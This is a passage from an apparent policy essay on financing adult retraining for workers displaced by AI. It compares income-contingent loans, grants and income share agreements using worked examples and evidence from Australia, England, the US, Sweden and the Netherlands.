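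Borrowers could cover one another's losses without help from taxpayers. In the $20,000 example, the lender could add a $5,500 surcharge to every loan. Workers who earned $90,000 or $60,000 would repay $25,500 each and the $40,000 worker would still repay $9,000, so the three together would repay the $60,000 they borrowed.

Borrowers can share the risk through a surcharge only if enough of them succeed. If AI pushed all of them into $40,000 jobs, a larger surcharge would raise nothing, because none of them would earn enough to owe it, and taxpayers would bear the loss.

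Even without such a shock, some courses lead to jobs that pay too little for borrowers to repay their loans. The Mitchell Institute's *Feasibility and design of tertiary education entitlement in Australia* raises this concern about mid-level vocational certificates, whose holders earn much less than university graduates.

### Why older borrowers cost more

Borrowers usually stop earning enough to repay when they retire. The next table shows the state's loss on the same $20,000 loan if every borrower retires at 65.

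| Age at the start of repayment | $90,000 job | $60,000 job | $40,000 job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | $0 | $0 | $11,000 | $3,667 |
| 55 | $0 | $0 | $15,500 | $5,167 |
| 60 | $0 | $8,750 | $17,750 | $8,833 |

At 60, even the borrower with the $60,000 job makes only five years of payments, and the average loss rises to 44% of the loan.

Young graduates also tend to earn more as they gain experience, so a low starting salary may not prevent full repayment. A displaced worker of 55 has less time for their pay to rise. Extending the repayment period is a common way to recover more from young borrowers, but it does little to recover more from older ones. *Student loans reform is a leap into the unknown* (2022) describes England's decision to forgive new loans after 40 years instead of 30. Someone who started repaying at 45 would be 85 when the loan was forgiven.

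A higher repayment rate would help more. At 16% instead of 9%, the 60-year-old with the $60,000 job would repay in full by 65. But the payments would be $4,000 a year, which is a lot for someone whose salary has just fallen by $20,000.

### How the loan can change behavior

Insurance of this kind creates moral hazard. Borrowers may keep their reported income below the repayment threshold or work less. They may also borrow more than they need, and colleges may charge more because students expect not to pay the full price.

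Borrowers have more reason to earn less if they don't expect to clear the debt. If a worker earning $60,000 who will eventually clear the loan turns down $1,000 of overtime, she repays $90 less this year but still owes that $90 later. A worker earning $40,000 who will never clear it saves the $90 for good. The loan therefore acts like a lasting 9% tax on extra earnings for people whose retraining has not raised their income enough to repay it.

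IPPR's *Student loans* calculates that this 9%, together with tax, national insurance and pension contributions, takes 42% of each extra pound that English graduates with Plan 2 loans earn between £28,470 and £50,270. Between £100,000 and £125,140, the combined deductions take 76%.

Borrowers who do not expect to repay in full also have little reason to care about the price. At earnings of $40,000, the worker repays $9,000 whether the course costs $20,000 or $30,000, and taxpayers cover the extra $10,000. *Increasing the price of a university degree does not significantly affect enrolment* (2021) found that higher prices did not noticeably deter Australian students with access to income-contingent loans. That is good for access to education, but it suggests a government cannot rely on students to keep prices down. Australia limits what students at public universities pay. A scheme that paid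 private training companies whatever they charged would invite large price rises.

There is some evidence that repayment terms affect how much people borrow. Sweden replaced income-contingent repayment with a fixed schedule, which made borrowing more expensive for students who expected low earnings and cheaper for those who expected high ones. Joensen and Mattana (2024) found that the share of low expected earners who took no loan rose by one percentage point, and the share of high expected earners who borrowed the maximum rose by two. These changes are small, and Sweden also loosened its limits on student earnings, so the repayment terms may not explain all of them.

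### What Australian borrowers did

The best evidence on how borrowers change their earnings comes from Australia's Higher Education Loan Programme (HELP). *Insurance Versus Moral Hazard in Income-Contingent Student Loan Repayment* (de Silva, 2024) uses tax records covering all four million people who had HELP debt between 1991 and 2019.

HELP's rules at the time gave borrowers an unusually strong reason to stay below the threshold. Borrowers who crossed it had to repay a percentage of their whole income, not just of the part above it. In 2005, a borrower who earned A$35,000 repaid nothing that year, but one who earned a dollar more had to repay about A$1,400.

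The government had just raised the threshold from about A$26,000 to A$35,000 for both existing and new borrowers. Before the change, an unusually large number of borrowers reported incomes just under A$26,000. Afterward, that cluster disappeared and a new one appeared just under A$35,000. People without student debt showed no such pattern, so a tax rule that affected everybody cannot explain it.

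Many borrowers seem to have worked less, though some may have hidden income. In the 2016 census, borrowers just below the threshold reported working about an hour a week less than those just above it. Clustering was much greater in jobs with flexible hours. Among hospitality workers, 80% more borrowers were just below the threshold than just above it, while among IT professionals the difference was only 5%. When de Silva excluded people with self-employment income, who can misreport their earnings more easily, clustering fell by only 4%.

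Borrowers with larger debts clustered more, as did those in occupations where pay rises little with age. Both groups are less likely to repay in full. To see why that matters, suppose p is the chance that a borrower will eventually repay, and i is the interest the borrower could earn elsewhere minus the rate on the loan. In a simple two-year version, avoiding the A$1,400 payment this year is worth:

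A$1,400 × (1 + i − p) / (1 + i)

With i at 2%, this comes to about A$27 for someone certain to repay next year, A$714 for someone with an even chance of doing so, and A$1,400 for someone who never will. De Silva estimates that about 60% of the clustering would disappear if everyone expected to repay. Most of the rest came from people who were short of cash and valued having the money now, even though they would owe it later.

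Displaced workers may have both motives, since many would have little time to repay and little savings. Australian borrowers over 40 clustered somewhat less than those under 25, but most of the older borrowers had not recently lost a job or taken out a new loan.

### Whether the insurance is worth the cost

De Silva then built a model of borrowers' working lives that reproduced the clustering, and used it to compare loan terms. The table shows the effect of moving a borrower from fixed payments over 25 years to each of four real schedules. The value to the borrower is the cash payment at graduation that they would consider as good as the move. All amounts are in 2005 Australian dollars.

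| Repayment schedule | Value to borrower | Cost to government | Cost of people working less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELP before the change | $7,023 | $967 | $582 |
| HELP after the change | $8,154 | $1,490 | $602 |
| US income-based repayment | $6,018 | $478 | $621 |
| US SAVE plan | $9,636 | $3,302 | $497 |

Under every repayment schedule, the insurance is worth far more to borrowers than it costs the government. The American income-based plan, which takes 10% of income above a threshold, would have made money if no borrowers had worked less in response. The Biden administration's SAVE plan cost the most, because it had a higher threshold and a rate of only 5%.

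De Silva also looked for the best repayment schedule that would cost the government no more than fixed payments. It takes 33% of income above about A$27,000. Most people who pay this high rate would clear their debts anyway, so it mainly makes them repay sooner. The government can then afford to collect nothing from the lowest earners. The schedule benefits borrowers as much as a 1.3% rise in lifetime spending would. If the insurance did not change how much people worked, the gain would be about 1.5%.

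Adding forgiveness after 20 years reduced the gain to about 1%. To pay for it, the government had to lower the repayment threshold, which took more money from people in their twenties to relieve people in their forties. This argument against forgiveness is weaker for a 45-year-old borrower, who would reach the end of the 20 years at about retirement age.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of income-contingent loans. The model's fixed loan never lets borrowers pause payments, although American lenders often do. The model also takes the choice of course and the size of the loan as given, so it leaves out extra borrowing and higher prices. Its borrowers start work at 22, so it cannot show how large the gain would be for someone who retrains at 45 or 55.

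### Why an English study found no effect

Britton and Gruber (2020), in *Do income contingent student loans reduce labor supply?*, looked for the same clustering in England and found none. They linked records of student loans from 1998 to 2008 with official tax data from 2001 to 2014, according to an earlier version of the study. They also compared how different groups' earnings changed over time, and again found no sign that the loans made people work less.

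The repayment rules probably explain most of the difference. An English borrower who earned one pound more than the threshold owed nine pence, whereas an Australian who earned one dollar more owed about A$1,400 and so had a much stronger reason to stay below it. De Silva's data support this explanation. Australian borrowers clustered much less at income tax thresholds where the rate rose by 12 or 13 cents per dollar, only on income above the threshold, than they did at the loan threshold.

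Britton and Gruber's published conclusion about England applies only to people earning close to the threshold, so it does not rule out the 9% deduction affecting people who earn more. A borrower well above the threshold might occasionally turn down an extra shift without creating a visible cluster in the data. Still, the two studies together clearly support applying the deduction only to income above the threshold.

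### When borrowers can choose

Adverse selection has caused little trouble in Australia because HELP is a good deal for almost everyone. It charges no real interest, so even a student who expects to become a surgeon gains nothing by borrowing from a bank instead. In 2022, students paid less than 10% of their fees up front.

The problem arises when successful borrowers have to cover other people's losses and can refuse. In the example with the $5,500 surcharge, a worker who was sure of getting the $90,000 job would prefer a bank loan at a modest rate to owing $25,500. If all such workers left, the lender would need $31,000 from each person who earned $60,000 to make up for the $40,000 earners. Workers who expected to earn $60,000 would then have reason to leave too, and the scheme would unravel.

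*Higher education funding* (2024) models students who can choose between an income-contingent loan and an ordinary one. Those with weak prospects use only the income-contingent loan. Some students with good prospects use only one type, while others combine the two, accepting some extra cost in return for protection. The market for income-contingent loans can therefore partly survive, especially if people are unsure how they will do, and someone entering a new occupation in middle age may be very unsure.

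Borrowers' poor decisions can also weaken adverse selection. Americans have long been able to choose between fixed and income-based plans, but *Minimizing the Repayment Cost of Federal Student Loans* (2022) cites research showing that most borrowers in distress could have been in a better plan. The insurance costs less because people who need it go without it.

A government can keep borrowers who expect high earnings in a scheme by subsidizing it, as Australia does, or by making everyone contribute. Private lenders can do neither, which is a central problem for income share agreements.

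### New rules in Australia and the United States

In July 2025, at the start of the 2025–26 tax year, Australia raised the income threshold for loan repayments to A$67,000. Borrowers now repay 15 cents of each dollar they earn between that and A$125,000, rather than a percentage of their whole income. Someone who earns A$67,001 owes 15 cents. Under the earlier terms given in *Income Contingent Loans* (Chapman, 2016), someone just above a threshold of A$54,000 owed 4% of their whole income, or about A$2,160.

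The change removes the reason to keep income just below the threshold. But borrowers who never expect to clear the debt now lose 15 cents of every extra dollar across a wide range of incomes, and could respond by working slightly less. Researchers would find this harder to detect than a cluster of incomes just below the threshold. Very high earners still owe 10% of their whole income, though most of them will repay in full.

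Under a US law passed in 2025, people who take out federal student loans from July 2026 can choose between fixed payments and a new Repayment Assistance Plan, which takes a percentage of the borrower's whole income. The rate starts at 1% for incomes just above $10,000 and rises by one percentage point with every further $10,000, up to 10%. Borrowers pay $50 a month less for each dependent.

These steps recreate the incentive Australia has just removed. A borrower without dependents who earns $60,000 owes 5%, or $3,000 a year. One more dollar of income raises the rate to 6% and the payment by $600. The jumps are smaller than the one de Silva studied, but there are many more of them, so it seems likely that some borrowers' incomes will cluster just below each step.

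The plan also gives less protection to people whose training fails. It has no income threshold for repayment, so even people with almost no income owe $10 a month. A borrower earning $40,000 owes $1,200 a year, compared with $450 in the worked example. The government cancels any interest that the monthly payment does not cover, so the debt does not grow, but it forgives the balance only after 30 years, when someone who began repaying at 45 would be 75.

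### The dispute over English loan terms

In England, people disagree about whether the government may change the insurance after borrowers have relied on it. When ministers announced Plan 2 loans in 2010, they said that the £21,000 repayment threshold would rise with average earnings from 2016. According to Panayi's *Treasury Committee calls out 'mis-sold' student loans*, governments froze it from 2016 to 2018 and again from 2021 to 2025. In the 2025 Budget, the chancellor announced another freeze, at £29,385 for three years from April 2027. The IFS estimates that affected borrowers will repay about £260 more in 2029–30 as a result.

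Freezing the repayment threshold does the most harm to the people the insurance is meant to protect. Suppose the government froze the $35,000 threshold in the worked example for three years after the first payment, while prices and pay rose by 3% a year. The worker with the $40,000 job would repay about $13,800 in today's money instead of $9,000. Workers earning $60,000 or $90,000 would still repay $20,000, but sooner.

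In July 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said the government had a "moral obligation" to reverse the freeze. Times Higher Education's *Reverse student loan threshold freeze and scrap RPI, MPs urge* (2026) reports that the committee found officials had mis-sold the loans, partly by not making clear that the terms could change. The freeze should raise £255 million in its first year and £355 million in 2029–30.

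Ministers have defended their right to change the terms. Times Higher Education's *Wrong to compare student loans to PPI scandal, says Jacqui Smith* reports that one minister, Rigby, argued that student loans differ from commercial ones because the state subsidizes them heavily and eventually writes them off. A bank would not offer such terms, but the subsidy is the insurance that borrowers thought they were getting, so its size is a poor reason for reducing it later.

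In its September reply, the government promised clearer guidance but no decision on the threshold (Times Higher Education, *UK government to clarify terms of ‘mis-sold’ student loans*, 2026). Dickinson writes that the practical result will be some new wording in the application process in spring 2027 (*Student loans are still broken and unfair*, 2026). The October Budget included no relief for borrowers, and Wonkhe's *Everything in the 2026 Budget for higher education and students* (2026) describes the money available for major loan reform as "limited-to-nonexistent". In November the Welsh Government adopted the same three-year freeze for its own Plan 2 borrowers (Mansfield, *Welsh Government freezes student loan repayment threshold for three years*, 2026).

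Governments sometimes change loan terms in borrowers' favor, as Australia did when it cut outstanding student debts by 20% in 2025. But a worker deciding at 45 whether to retrain needs to know what will happen if the new career fails at 55, and AI could make it harder for governments to keep the terms they promised. If AI left many borrowers on low pay at once, repayments would fall while spending on unemployment benefits rose, and freezing the repayment threshold would be one of the easiest ways to raise money. Writing the threshold and the forgiveness date into each borrower's contract would protect borrowers better than warning them that both may change, but taxpayers would then bear all of any unexpected loss.

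## Whether loans get adults to retrain, and whether retraining pays

Loans for adults make sense if lack of money stops people from retraining, and if a course raises their pay enough to cover its cost. Adult loan programs in Europe suggest that money is only one of several obstacles, and that tuition is often a smaller problem than lost wages. Whether retraining pays depends heavily on the course and on how long the new skill keeps its value.

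### Tuition loans in England and the Netherlands

Since 2013, England has lent adults the fees for many college courses through Advanced Learner Loans. The Department for Education's *Advanced learner loans* counts 118,950 people who studied with a loan in 2016/17. About 93% of them were taking Level 3 courses, roughly the standard of school-leaving exams.

The government had just extended the loans from people aged 24 and over to those aged 19 and over, according to the Department for Education's *Further education and skills*. The next year, the number of borrowers aged 19 to 23 rose by 10%, but the number aged 24 and over fell by 12%, from 98,600 to 86,500. Gordon Marsden, then an opposition skills spokesman, told FE Week (*Advanced learner loan participation falls for first time*) that older people, whom the loans were originally meant to retrain, were increasingly reluctant to take them.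 New lending was still shrinking in 2025–26.

The government cancels the remaining debt on a loan for an Access to Higher Education course, which prepares adults for university, if the student goes on to complete a higher education course. It cancelled about £36 million this way in 2025–26. This write-off rewards students who succeed, unlike the forgiveness in an income-contingent loan, which protects people whose training fails.

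The Lifelong Learning Entitlement will replace university loans and the Advanced Learner Loans for Levels 4 to 6. *Budget 2024 lifelong learning entitlement delayed again* (Chowen, 2024) reports that governments postponed it twice. The entitlement covers courses that start from January 2027, so nobody had studied under it by early December 2026. *What the Lifelong Learning Entitlement means for you* (The Education Hub, 2026) describes funding of up to £39,160, equivalent to four years' study, which people can spend on short courses as well as full degrees.

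The entitlement may do less for workers displaced by AI than this sum suggests. Many of them already have degrees, and a graduate who had used three of the four years would have only about £9,790 left, though those who study priority skills may get more. Help with living costs is available only for in-person courses. The entitlement still doesn't cover Level 3 courses, which most adult borrowers took in 2016/17.

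In 2017 the Netherlands introduced a tuition loan, the lifelong learning credit, for people up to age 55 who do not qualify for ordinary student finance. *Onderzoek Levenlanglerenkrediet* (van den Ende, de Klaver and colleagues, 2019) found that 6,837 people used it in its first year, borrowing €1,734 each on average. About two thirds studied part-time. Of the users surveyed, 45% said they would probably or certainly not have taken the course without the loan. If they were right, the credit led about 3,100 more people to study for €11.9 million in lending, which is cheap even if some never repay.

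The researchers also surveyed 3,066 people who could have used the credit but had not. Only 10% knew it well, and 47% said a reason they hadn't used it was that they didn't know about it. Another 21% were not studying and had no plans to. About 18% gave other financial reasons, and 58% of that group, or about one in ten of all non-users, objected to student debt on principle.

A milder dislike of debt was much more common. Only 26% of non-users felt positive about borrowing for education, compared with 63% of users, and 8% of non-users expected to use the credit. Of those who disliked its terms, 41% objected to repayments that depend on income, although these protect borrowers if their pay falls. Better publicity would probably help, but the government acknowledged in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, that many non-users had no plans to study or did not need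 the loan.

### Sweden pays for lost wages

Tuition is often the smaller part of the cost of retraining. If the 45-year-old with the $60,000 job offer turns it down to spend a year on a $20,000 course, retraining costs $80,000 in tuition and lost pay, and a tuition loan covers a quarter of that.

Swedish students pay no tuition, so transition study support, which Sweden introduced in 2023, helps with living costs. It gives established workers a grant for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. In 2025 the grant was up to 24,200 kronor a month before tax, and people with higher former incomes could borrow up to about 15,200 more. Applicants must have worked at least 16 hours a week for eight of the past 14 years, and must also have worked recently. This rule excludes most young people, including graduates who have never been hired.

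Demand for Sweden's transition study support was high. *Erfarenheter av omställningsstudiestöd* (2025), an evaluation by the Swedish student aid agency CSN, reports that 68,900 people had applied by the end of 2024. Only 23% of those who had received a decision were approved. Many early applicants were ineligible, but in the second round the most common reason for rejection was that the money for public-sector workers had run out. CSN could not give public-sector applicants the unspent money reserved for private-sector workers.

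Slow decisions also put people off. Applicants aged 40 and over were more than twice as likely as younger ones to be turned down because they had not enrolled in the course. CSN thinks older people are less willing to start studying before they know whether they will get the money. CSN says in its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, that waiting times have since fallen.

The grant attracted many people who would have studied anyway. Of the about 5,200 people who received it in 2023, 33% said they would not, or probably would not, have started their course without it, so the program produced roughly 1,700 extra students that year. About half of all recipients would have used ordinary student aid, and giving them the more generous support cost an extra 206 million kronor.

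About half of grant recipients also took the loan. Some were already repaying earlier student loans, and they paid a larger share of what they owed each year than the average borrower. This is encouraging for lenders, but almost all recipients had a job when they started studying, and people who have already lost their jobs may find it harder to repay.

These programs differ too much for a clean comparison, and their estimates of extra students rely on people guessing what they would otherwise have done. They suggest that tuition loans can help people who study part-time while working, and that full-time retraining requires help with living costs. Information matters too. American job seekers choose among more than 75,000 training programs without comparable data on results, according to Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*

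### Whether retraining raises pay

The US Department of Labor tested publicly funded training in a randomized experiment under the Workforce Investment Act, a 1998 law that gave job seekers training vouchers. Some participants could get funded training, while others could get only counseling and help with job search. Over the next two and a half years, access to funded training did not clearly raise earnings. But some people in the comparison group found other ways to pay for training, so the experiment tested the value of the funding more than that of the training. Jacobs and Canedy report that earlier randomized trials of American programs also found no statistically significant gains.

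Training under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had better results in Hyman's (2018) *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, which followed about 300,000 displaced workers. The study compared similar workers whose chances of getting training differed because some investigators were stricter than others. This matters because people who choose to retrain may be more determined than those who don't, and would have earned more anyway.

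Workers who joined the program gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total. Hyman attributes a third of the gain to higher wages and the rest to more work. In areas with high unemployment, training also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

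The program's training cost about $10,000 a year for two years, and extended unemployment benefits cost another $15,000 a year, so public spending was about as large as the gain in earnings. Hyman estimates an annual return of between 0% and 9.1%, and considers this a lower bound, partly because some workers in the approved group never used the program. A worker who had borrowed $20,000 for the training would still have gained about $30,000 before tax, but would have needed money to live on during the course.

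The gains also faded, and by the tenth year retrained workers earned no more per year than those who had not retrained. If the gain started at $10,000 a year and fell evenly to zero by year ten, more than half of the $50,000 would come in the first three years. Such training could still be worthwhile for a 55-year-old, but a young worker could not count on the gains lasting a whole career.

Hyman thinks the gains faded because the new skills became obsolete. Most of the training was vocational, and the gains faded only in states where courses were short. But the gap in annual earnings would also close if workers who did not retrain slowly caught up, so the fading alone does not prove that the skills lost their value.

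An earlier evaluation of TAA, however, found little effect. In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) compared participants with similar people who claimed unemployment benefits. Hyman points out that they followed workers for only four years, and that many participants finished training during a severe downturn, while the comparison group could have found jobs before it.

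Programs built around particular industries have a better record. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2022 review by the economist Lawrence Katz and others, who found "substantial and persistent" gains in earnings. These programs choose industries where local employers are hiring, screen applicants, teach both technical and workplace skills, and help participants with problems outside the classroom. A loan that anyone can use for any course may not produce the same gains, because some borrowers would be people these programs turn away.

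A government could instead limit loans to courses with good prospects, but it would have to judge those prospects well. In Sweden, organizations that help workers change jobs advise CSN on whether a course will improve the applicant's position in the labor market. They supported 87% of proposed courses, opposed 2% and gave no opinion on the rest, so their advice does little to limit the choice of courses.

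### Retraining from AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matches workers in about 108,000 cases of federally funded training in the United States between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only job-search help. After training, workers from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, a gain of roughly 14%. Workers from less exposed occupations gained more.

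Exposed workers who trained for occupations where AI could do much of the work gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for all exposed workers. A customer service agent, for example, might gain more by training as a nurse than by learning to do office work with AI.

In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that the gains for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations. Another possible reason, suggested in the earlier version, is that employers were short of workers in those years and may have been more willing to hire people with new qualifications. If so, the gains could shrink when many displaced workers compete for the same jobs.

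Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic about the same federal program. They examined 23 million records from 2017 to 2023, mostly of people who received job-search help but no training. About 45% of participants with adequate records returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Among those who trained, more than three quarters earned more afterward, but only 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29% to jobs with less routine manual work.

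Pay can rise after training for reasons other than the training. People often enroll just after an unusually bad period, and their pay would partly recover without training. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing trainees with people who had similar earnings beforehand, but they cannot rule out differences in motivation. Jacobs and Canedy's measure has a different weakness for this purpose, because a job with less routine work can be more exposed to AI. Jacobs and Canedy found the most promising results for apprenticeships, which made up only 2% of federal training in 2023–24.

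The study of AI-exposed workers also covers only nine months after training. The worker in the running example, who earns $60,000 a year, needs about nine years to repay a $20,000 loan, so the study provides little evidence about whether the new skill will stay useful until the loan is repaid.

### When the new skill loses value too

Repeat obsolescence occurs when technology also devalues the skill a worker retrained in. It is hard to predict which skills are at risk. In 2016, White House economists expected 1.3 million truck drivers to face competition from self-driving vehicles by 2026, according to Hyman. Yet heavy truck driving was the most common occupation after federal training in Jacobs and Canedy's data, at 16% of trainees. Many of them may have had several good years in the job that they would have missed if a cautious adviser had talked them out of it.

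Suppose the 45-year-old retrains, earns $60,000 for five years, and then has to take a $40,000 job because AI has overtaken the new skill. The loan is the same as before: $20,000 with no real interest, repaid at 9% of income above $35,000, with forgiveness after 20 years. Leaving out any break between jobs, the worker repays:

5 × $2,250 + 15 × $450 = $18,000

The state forgives the remaining $2,000. The worker, meanwhile, loses $20,000 a year in pay for 15 years, or $300,000.

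If pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000 after n years, the loan is fully repaid within 20 years only if:

$2,250 × n + $450 × (20 − n) ≥ $20,000

The skill therefore has to last a little over six years for the state to get all its money back. If the worker started repaying at 55 and retired at 65, the same fall in pay after five years would leave $6,500 unpaid. For people close to retirement, wage insurance may be a better use of public money, because it does not depend on a new skill lasting.

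The state's loss grows if the worker borrows again. Suppose a second $20,000 course, taken after the first fall in pay, restores the $60,000 salary for another five years before pay drops back to $40,000. Over 20 years the worker repays $27,000 of the $40,000 borrowed, and the state loses $13,000. The second course is still worthwhile, because it adds $100,000 to the worker's pay, which leaves a gain of $40,000 after subtracting the full cost of the course and a year without the $40,000 salary.

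A successful course can therefore pay off even if the skill lasts only five years, provided people can afford to take another. Dynan and colleagues favor training short enough for workers to start new jobs quickly and retrain later if necessary. Hyman's results suggest a drawback, since the gains from TAA faded where courses were short. The gains from longer training may last longer, but a worker who spends three years on it loses more if AI soon makes the new skills obsolete. While AI is changing quickly, short courses with a right to borrow again seem safer, especially for older workers.

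### Grants, loans and mixtures

Obsolescence costs the state much more when loans cover living expenses as well as tuition. Suppose the worker needs $30,000 to live on during a one-year course, on top of the $20,000 in fees. The table shows what taxpayers pay if the state gives the worker the whole $50,000, lends it all on the same income-contingent terms, or gives $30,000 for living costs and lends the $20,000 for fees.

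| Pay after retraining | Grant for everything | Loan for everything | Grant for living costs, loan for fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 throughout | $50,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $60,000 throughout | $50,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| $60,000 for five years, then $40,000 | $50,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| $40,000 throughout | $50,000 | $41,000 | $41,000 |

With an ordinary loan, taxpayers would pay nothing unless the worker defaulted. A worker earning $40,000 would owe $5,000 a year for ten years, and would bear the cost of the failed course on top of the low pay.

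Combining a living-cost grant with a loan costs taxpayers more than lending the full amount only when retraining succeeds. A worker whose pay falls to $40,000 after five years repays $18,000 either way, and one who earns $40,000 throughout repays $9,000. For both, the income-contingent loan already works like a large grant. The living-cost grant mainly benefits the worker who earns $90,000, who keeps $30,000 that they would have repaid under the full loan.

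That is a strong argument for lending people money for living costs instead of giving it to them, as long as they are willing to borrow. Judging by the Dutch survey, many adults are not. A worker who refuses a $50,000 loan, without realizing how little of it a low earner would repay, gets no training. The grant may persuade that worker to retrain, but the Swedish experience suggests that much of the money would go to people who would have studied anyway. A government could limit this waste by reserving grants for people who have lost their jobs or have low household incomes, and lending to everyone else.

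The full loan also makes public spending less predictable. Most of its cost arises only if the new skills lose their value, so it looks far cheaper than the mixture at the start. Suppose 100,000 workers retrain and all expect to earn $60,000 until they retire. If they do, taxpayers lose $500 million on the full loans. If AI cuts their pay to $40,000 after five years, the loss rises to $3.2 billion. With the mixture, the cost rises only from $3 billion to $3.2 billion.

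## Income share agreements and the problem of who signs up

If AI cuts the pay of people who retrained with income-contingent loans, taxpayers lose whatever those people can no longer repay. Under an income share agreement (ISA), the loss falls on whoever funded the course, usually the school or a private investor. The student pays a fixed share of earnings for a set number of years. Unlike with a loan, there is no balance to clear, so high earners pay more than the funding they received, and low earners may pay less.

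Suppose the 45-year-old pays for the $20,000 course with 5% of earnings over the next eight years. The table compares the total payments with those on the earlier income-contingent loan, which took 9% of income above $35,000 and charged no real interest.

| Pay after retraining | ISA: 5% for eight years | Income-contingent loan |
|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $36,000 | $20,000 |
| $60,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
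| $40,000 | $16,000 | $9,000 |

If the three results are equally likely, the funder collects an average of about $25,300, a return of roughly 5.6% a year. The ISA costs more than the loan at every salary because taxpayers subsidize the loan. Many ISAs have an income threshold, below which the student pays nothing, and a cap on total payments. Both reduce what the funder collects, so the funder has to charge a larger share of income.

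### Friedman's proposal and the missing market

The economist Milton Friedman proposed the idea in 1955. Businesses often pay for risky projects by selling shares, because a shareholder who may lose everything can also make a large profit. Friedman suggested that investors could pay for training in the same way and "'buy' a share in an individual's earnings prospects". He thought the federal government could run such a scheme most cheaply.

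Private companies have tried to sell these contracts since then, with little success. In *Opportunity Unraveled*, Herbst and Hendren (2021) report that one early provider, My Rich Uncle, went bankrupt, and that the companies then in the market had sold at most a few thousand contracts in total. They argue that adverse selection destroyed the market, because students who expect low pay are the most eager to promise a share of it.

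Hendren had already used workers' predictions about their own jobs to test the market for job-loss insurance, and he and Herbst used a similar method here. In 2012, a US government survey asked more than 20,000 first-year college students what job and salary they expected, how likely they were to graduate and how much their parents supported them. Herbst and Hendren compared the answers with what the students were doing in 2017.

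Students' answers about their expectations helped predict their later pay, even among students with similar grades, test scores, fields of study, colleges and family incomes. An investor could see all of those things but not what the students expected. Herbst and Hendren estimate that students could already predict slightly more than half of the variation in their later pay when they enrolled. The rest was uncertainty they would have paid something to reduce.

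### Why a typical student refuses

The median student expected to earn $20,310 in 2017, a figure that is low because it allows for the chance of having no job. Students who expected that much or less earned an average of $12,373, so an investor who could not tell them apart could pay only $12,373 for a claim on a year of their earnings. The median student would give up $1.64 of expected earnings for every $1 received.

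Because people dislike risk, that student would accept somewhat less than $20,310, but not less than $15,824. An investor who paid $15,824 would also attract everyone with worse prospects and lose about 22% of the money. Offering less would drive away the remaining students with the best prospects, and the market would unravel as the insurance market does.

Herbst and Hendren found the same problem with three kinds of loan that would be forgiven if something went wrong. The last column follows from their estimates of the discount students would accept.

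| Contract | Repayment needed per $1 | Most the middle student would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings | $1.64 | About $1.28 |
| Loan forgiven if the student doesn't graduate | $1.76 | About $1.14 |
| Loan forgiven if the student has no job | $1.19 | About $1.05 |
| Loan forgiven if the student falls behind on other student debt | $1.87 | About $1.06 |

In later slides, Hendren and Herbst put the most that students would repay under an earnings contract slightly lower, at $1.21. The market still failed when they assumed that students disliked risk more strongly or paid an interest rate 10 percentage points higher than investors did. Overconfidence would make the problem worse, because students who expect high salaries will want a high price for a share of them. These students expected an average salary of $64,000 in their chosen occupations.

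Displaced workers might be easier to insure. They have a work history that an investor can check, and they may know little about how they will do in a new occupation. They may also value the protection more. Herbst and Hendren assume that spending falls by only 23 cents for each dollar of lost income, which seems low for a 45-year-old with a mortgage and no savings. But older workers know things that an investor does not, such as how soon they hope to retire, and no one seems to have measured how much this private knowledge would cost a funder.

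### Why moral hazard matters less

An ISA also gives people a reason to earn less. Herbst and Hendren argue that this incentive cannot explain the missing market, because a very small contract would barely change anyone's behavior. Hendren made the same argument about job-loss insurance.

If a worker earned $200 a year less for each percentage point of pay they signed away, an investor with a 1% share of a $60,000 salary would expect $600 a year and lose $2 of it. With a 10% share, the worker would earn $2,000 less and the investor would lose $200 of an expected $6,000. The loss grows from 0.3% to 3.3% of expected payments, so an investor could avoid most of it by keeping contracts small.

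Taking a smaller share of income does not help with adverse selection. If the investor expects people who sign up to earn $60,000, but they would earn $50,000 with or without the contract, the investor loses a sixth of the expected payments whether the share is 1% or 10%.

This argument is about whether any market can exist. Moral hazard could still limit how much training investors will pay for. A 1% share of the 45-year-old's earnings would not fund a $20,000 course. In *Risks to Human Capital*, Ebrahimian and Wachter model an economy in which moral hazard alone sometimes stops investors from paying for worthwhile training.

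### The case for a subsidy

A government could subsidize the difference between what investors need and what students will repay. Herbst and Hendren think it should, because students value the insurance at more than it costs, after accounting for its effect on their work. They first estimated that each dollar of net public spending on the subsidy would be worth $1.86 to students. In later slides, they lower this to about $1.20 if the subsidy does not lead anyone to get more education. If it does, graduates may earn more and pay more tax, and the subsidy could pay for itself.

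The lower estimate makes the case less striking, but the subsidy is still worth more than its cost. The subsidy also depends on voluntary enrollment, so the funder has to expect participants with worse prospects than average. A compulsory scheme would avoid this selection problem.

### Yale's pooled debt

In 1971 Yale University began letting students postpone part of their tuition and repay it as a percentage of their future income. The economist James Tobin helped design the plan. The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Plan Opens Option* (1971) reports that 1,350 students, nearly a quarter of the university's students, joined in the first semester.

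Unlike an ordinary ISA, Yale's plan had a balance to repay. Yale combined the loans of each year's students into one debt, and everyone had to keep paying until the group had cleared it or 35 years had passed. Successful graduates were therefore insuring classmates who earned little and classmates who stopped paying. If 20 of 100 students with equal debts defaulted, the other 80 would each owe 25% more, before interest.

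Adverse selection was possible even after everybody had signed, because students who expected high incomes could leave at graduation by paying 150% of the amount they had received (Mumford, 2020, *Student Selection into an Income Share Agreement*). A future surgeon who did so would pay more than their own tuition cost, but far less than the group might have collected from them over 35 years.

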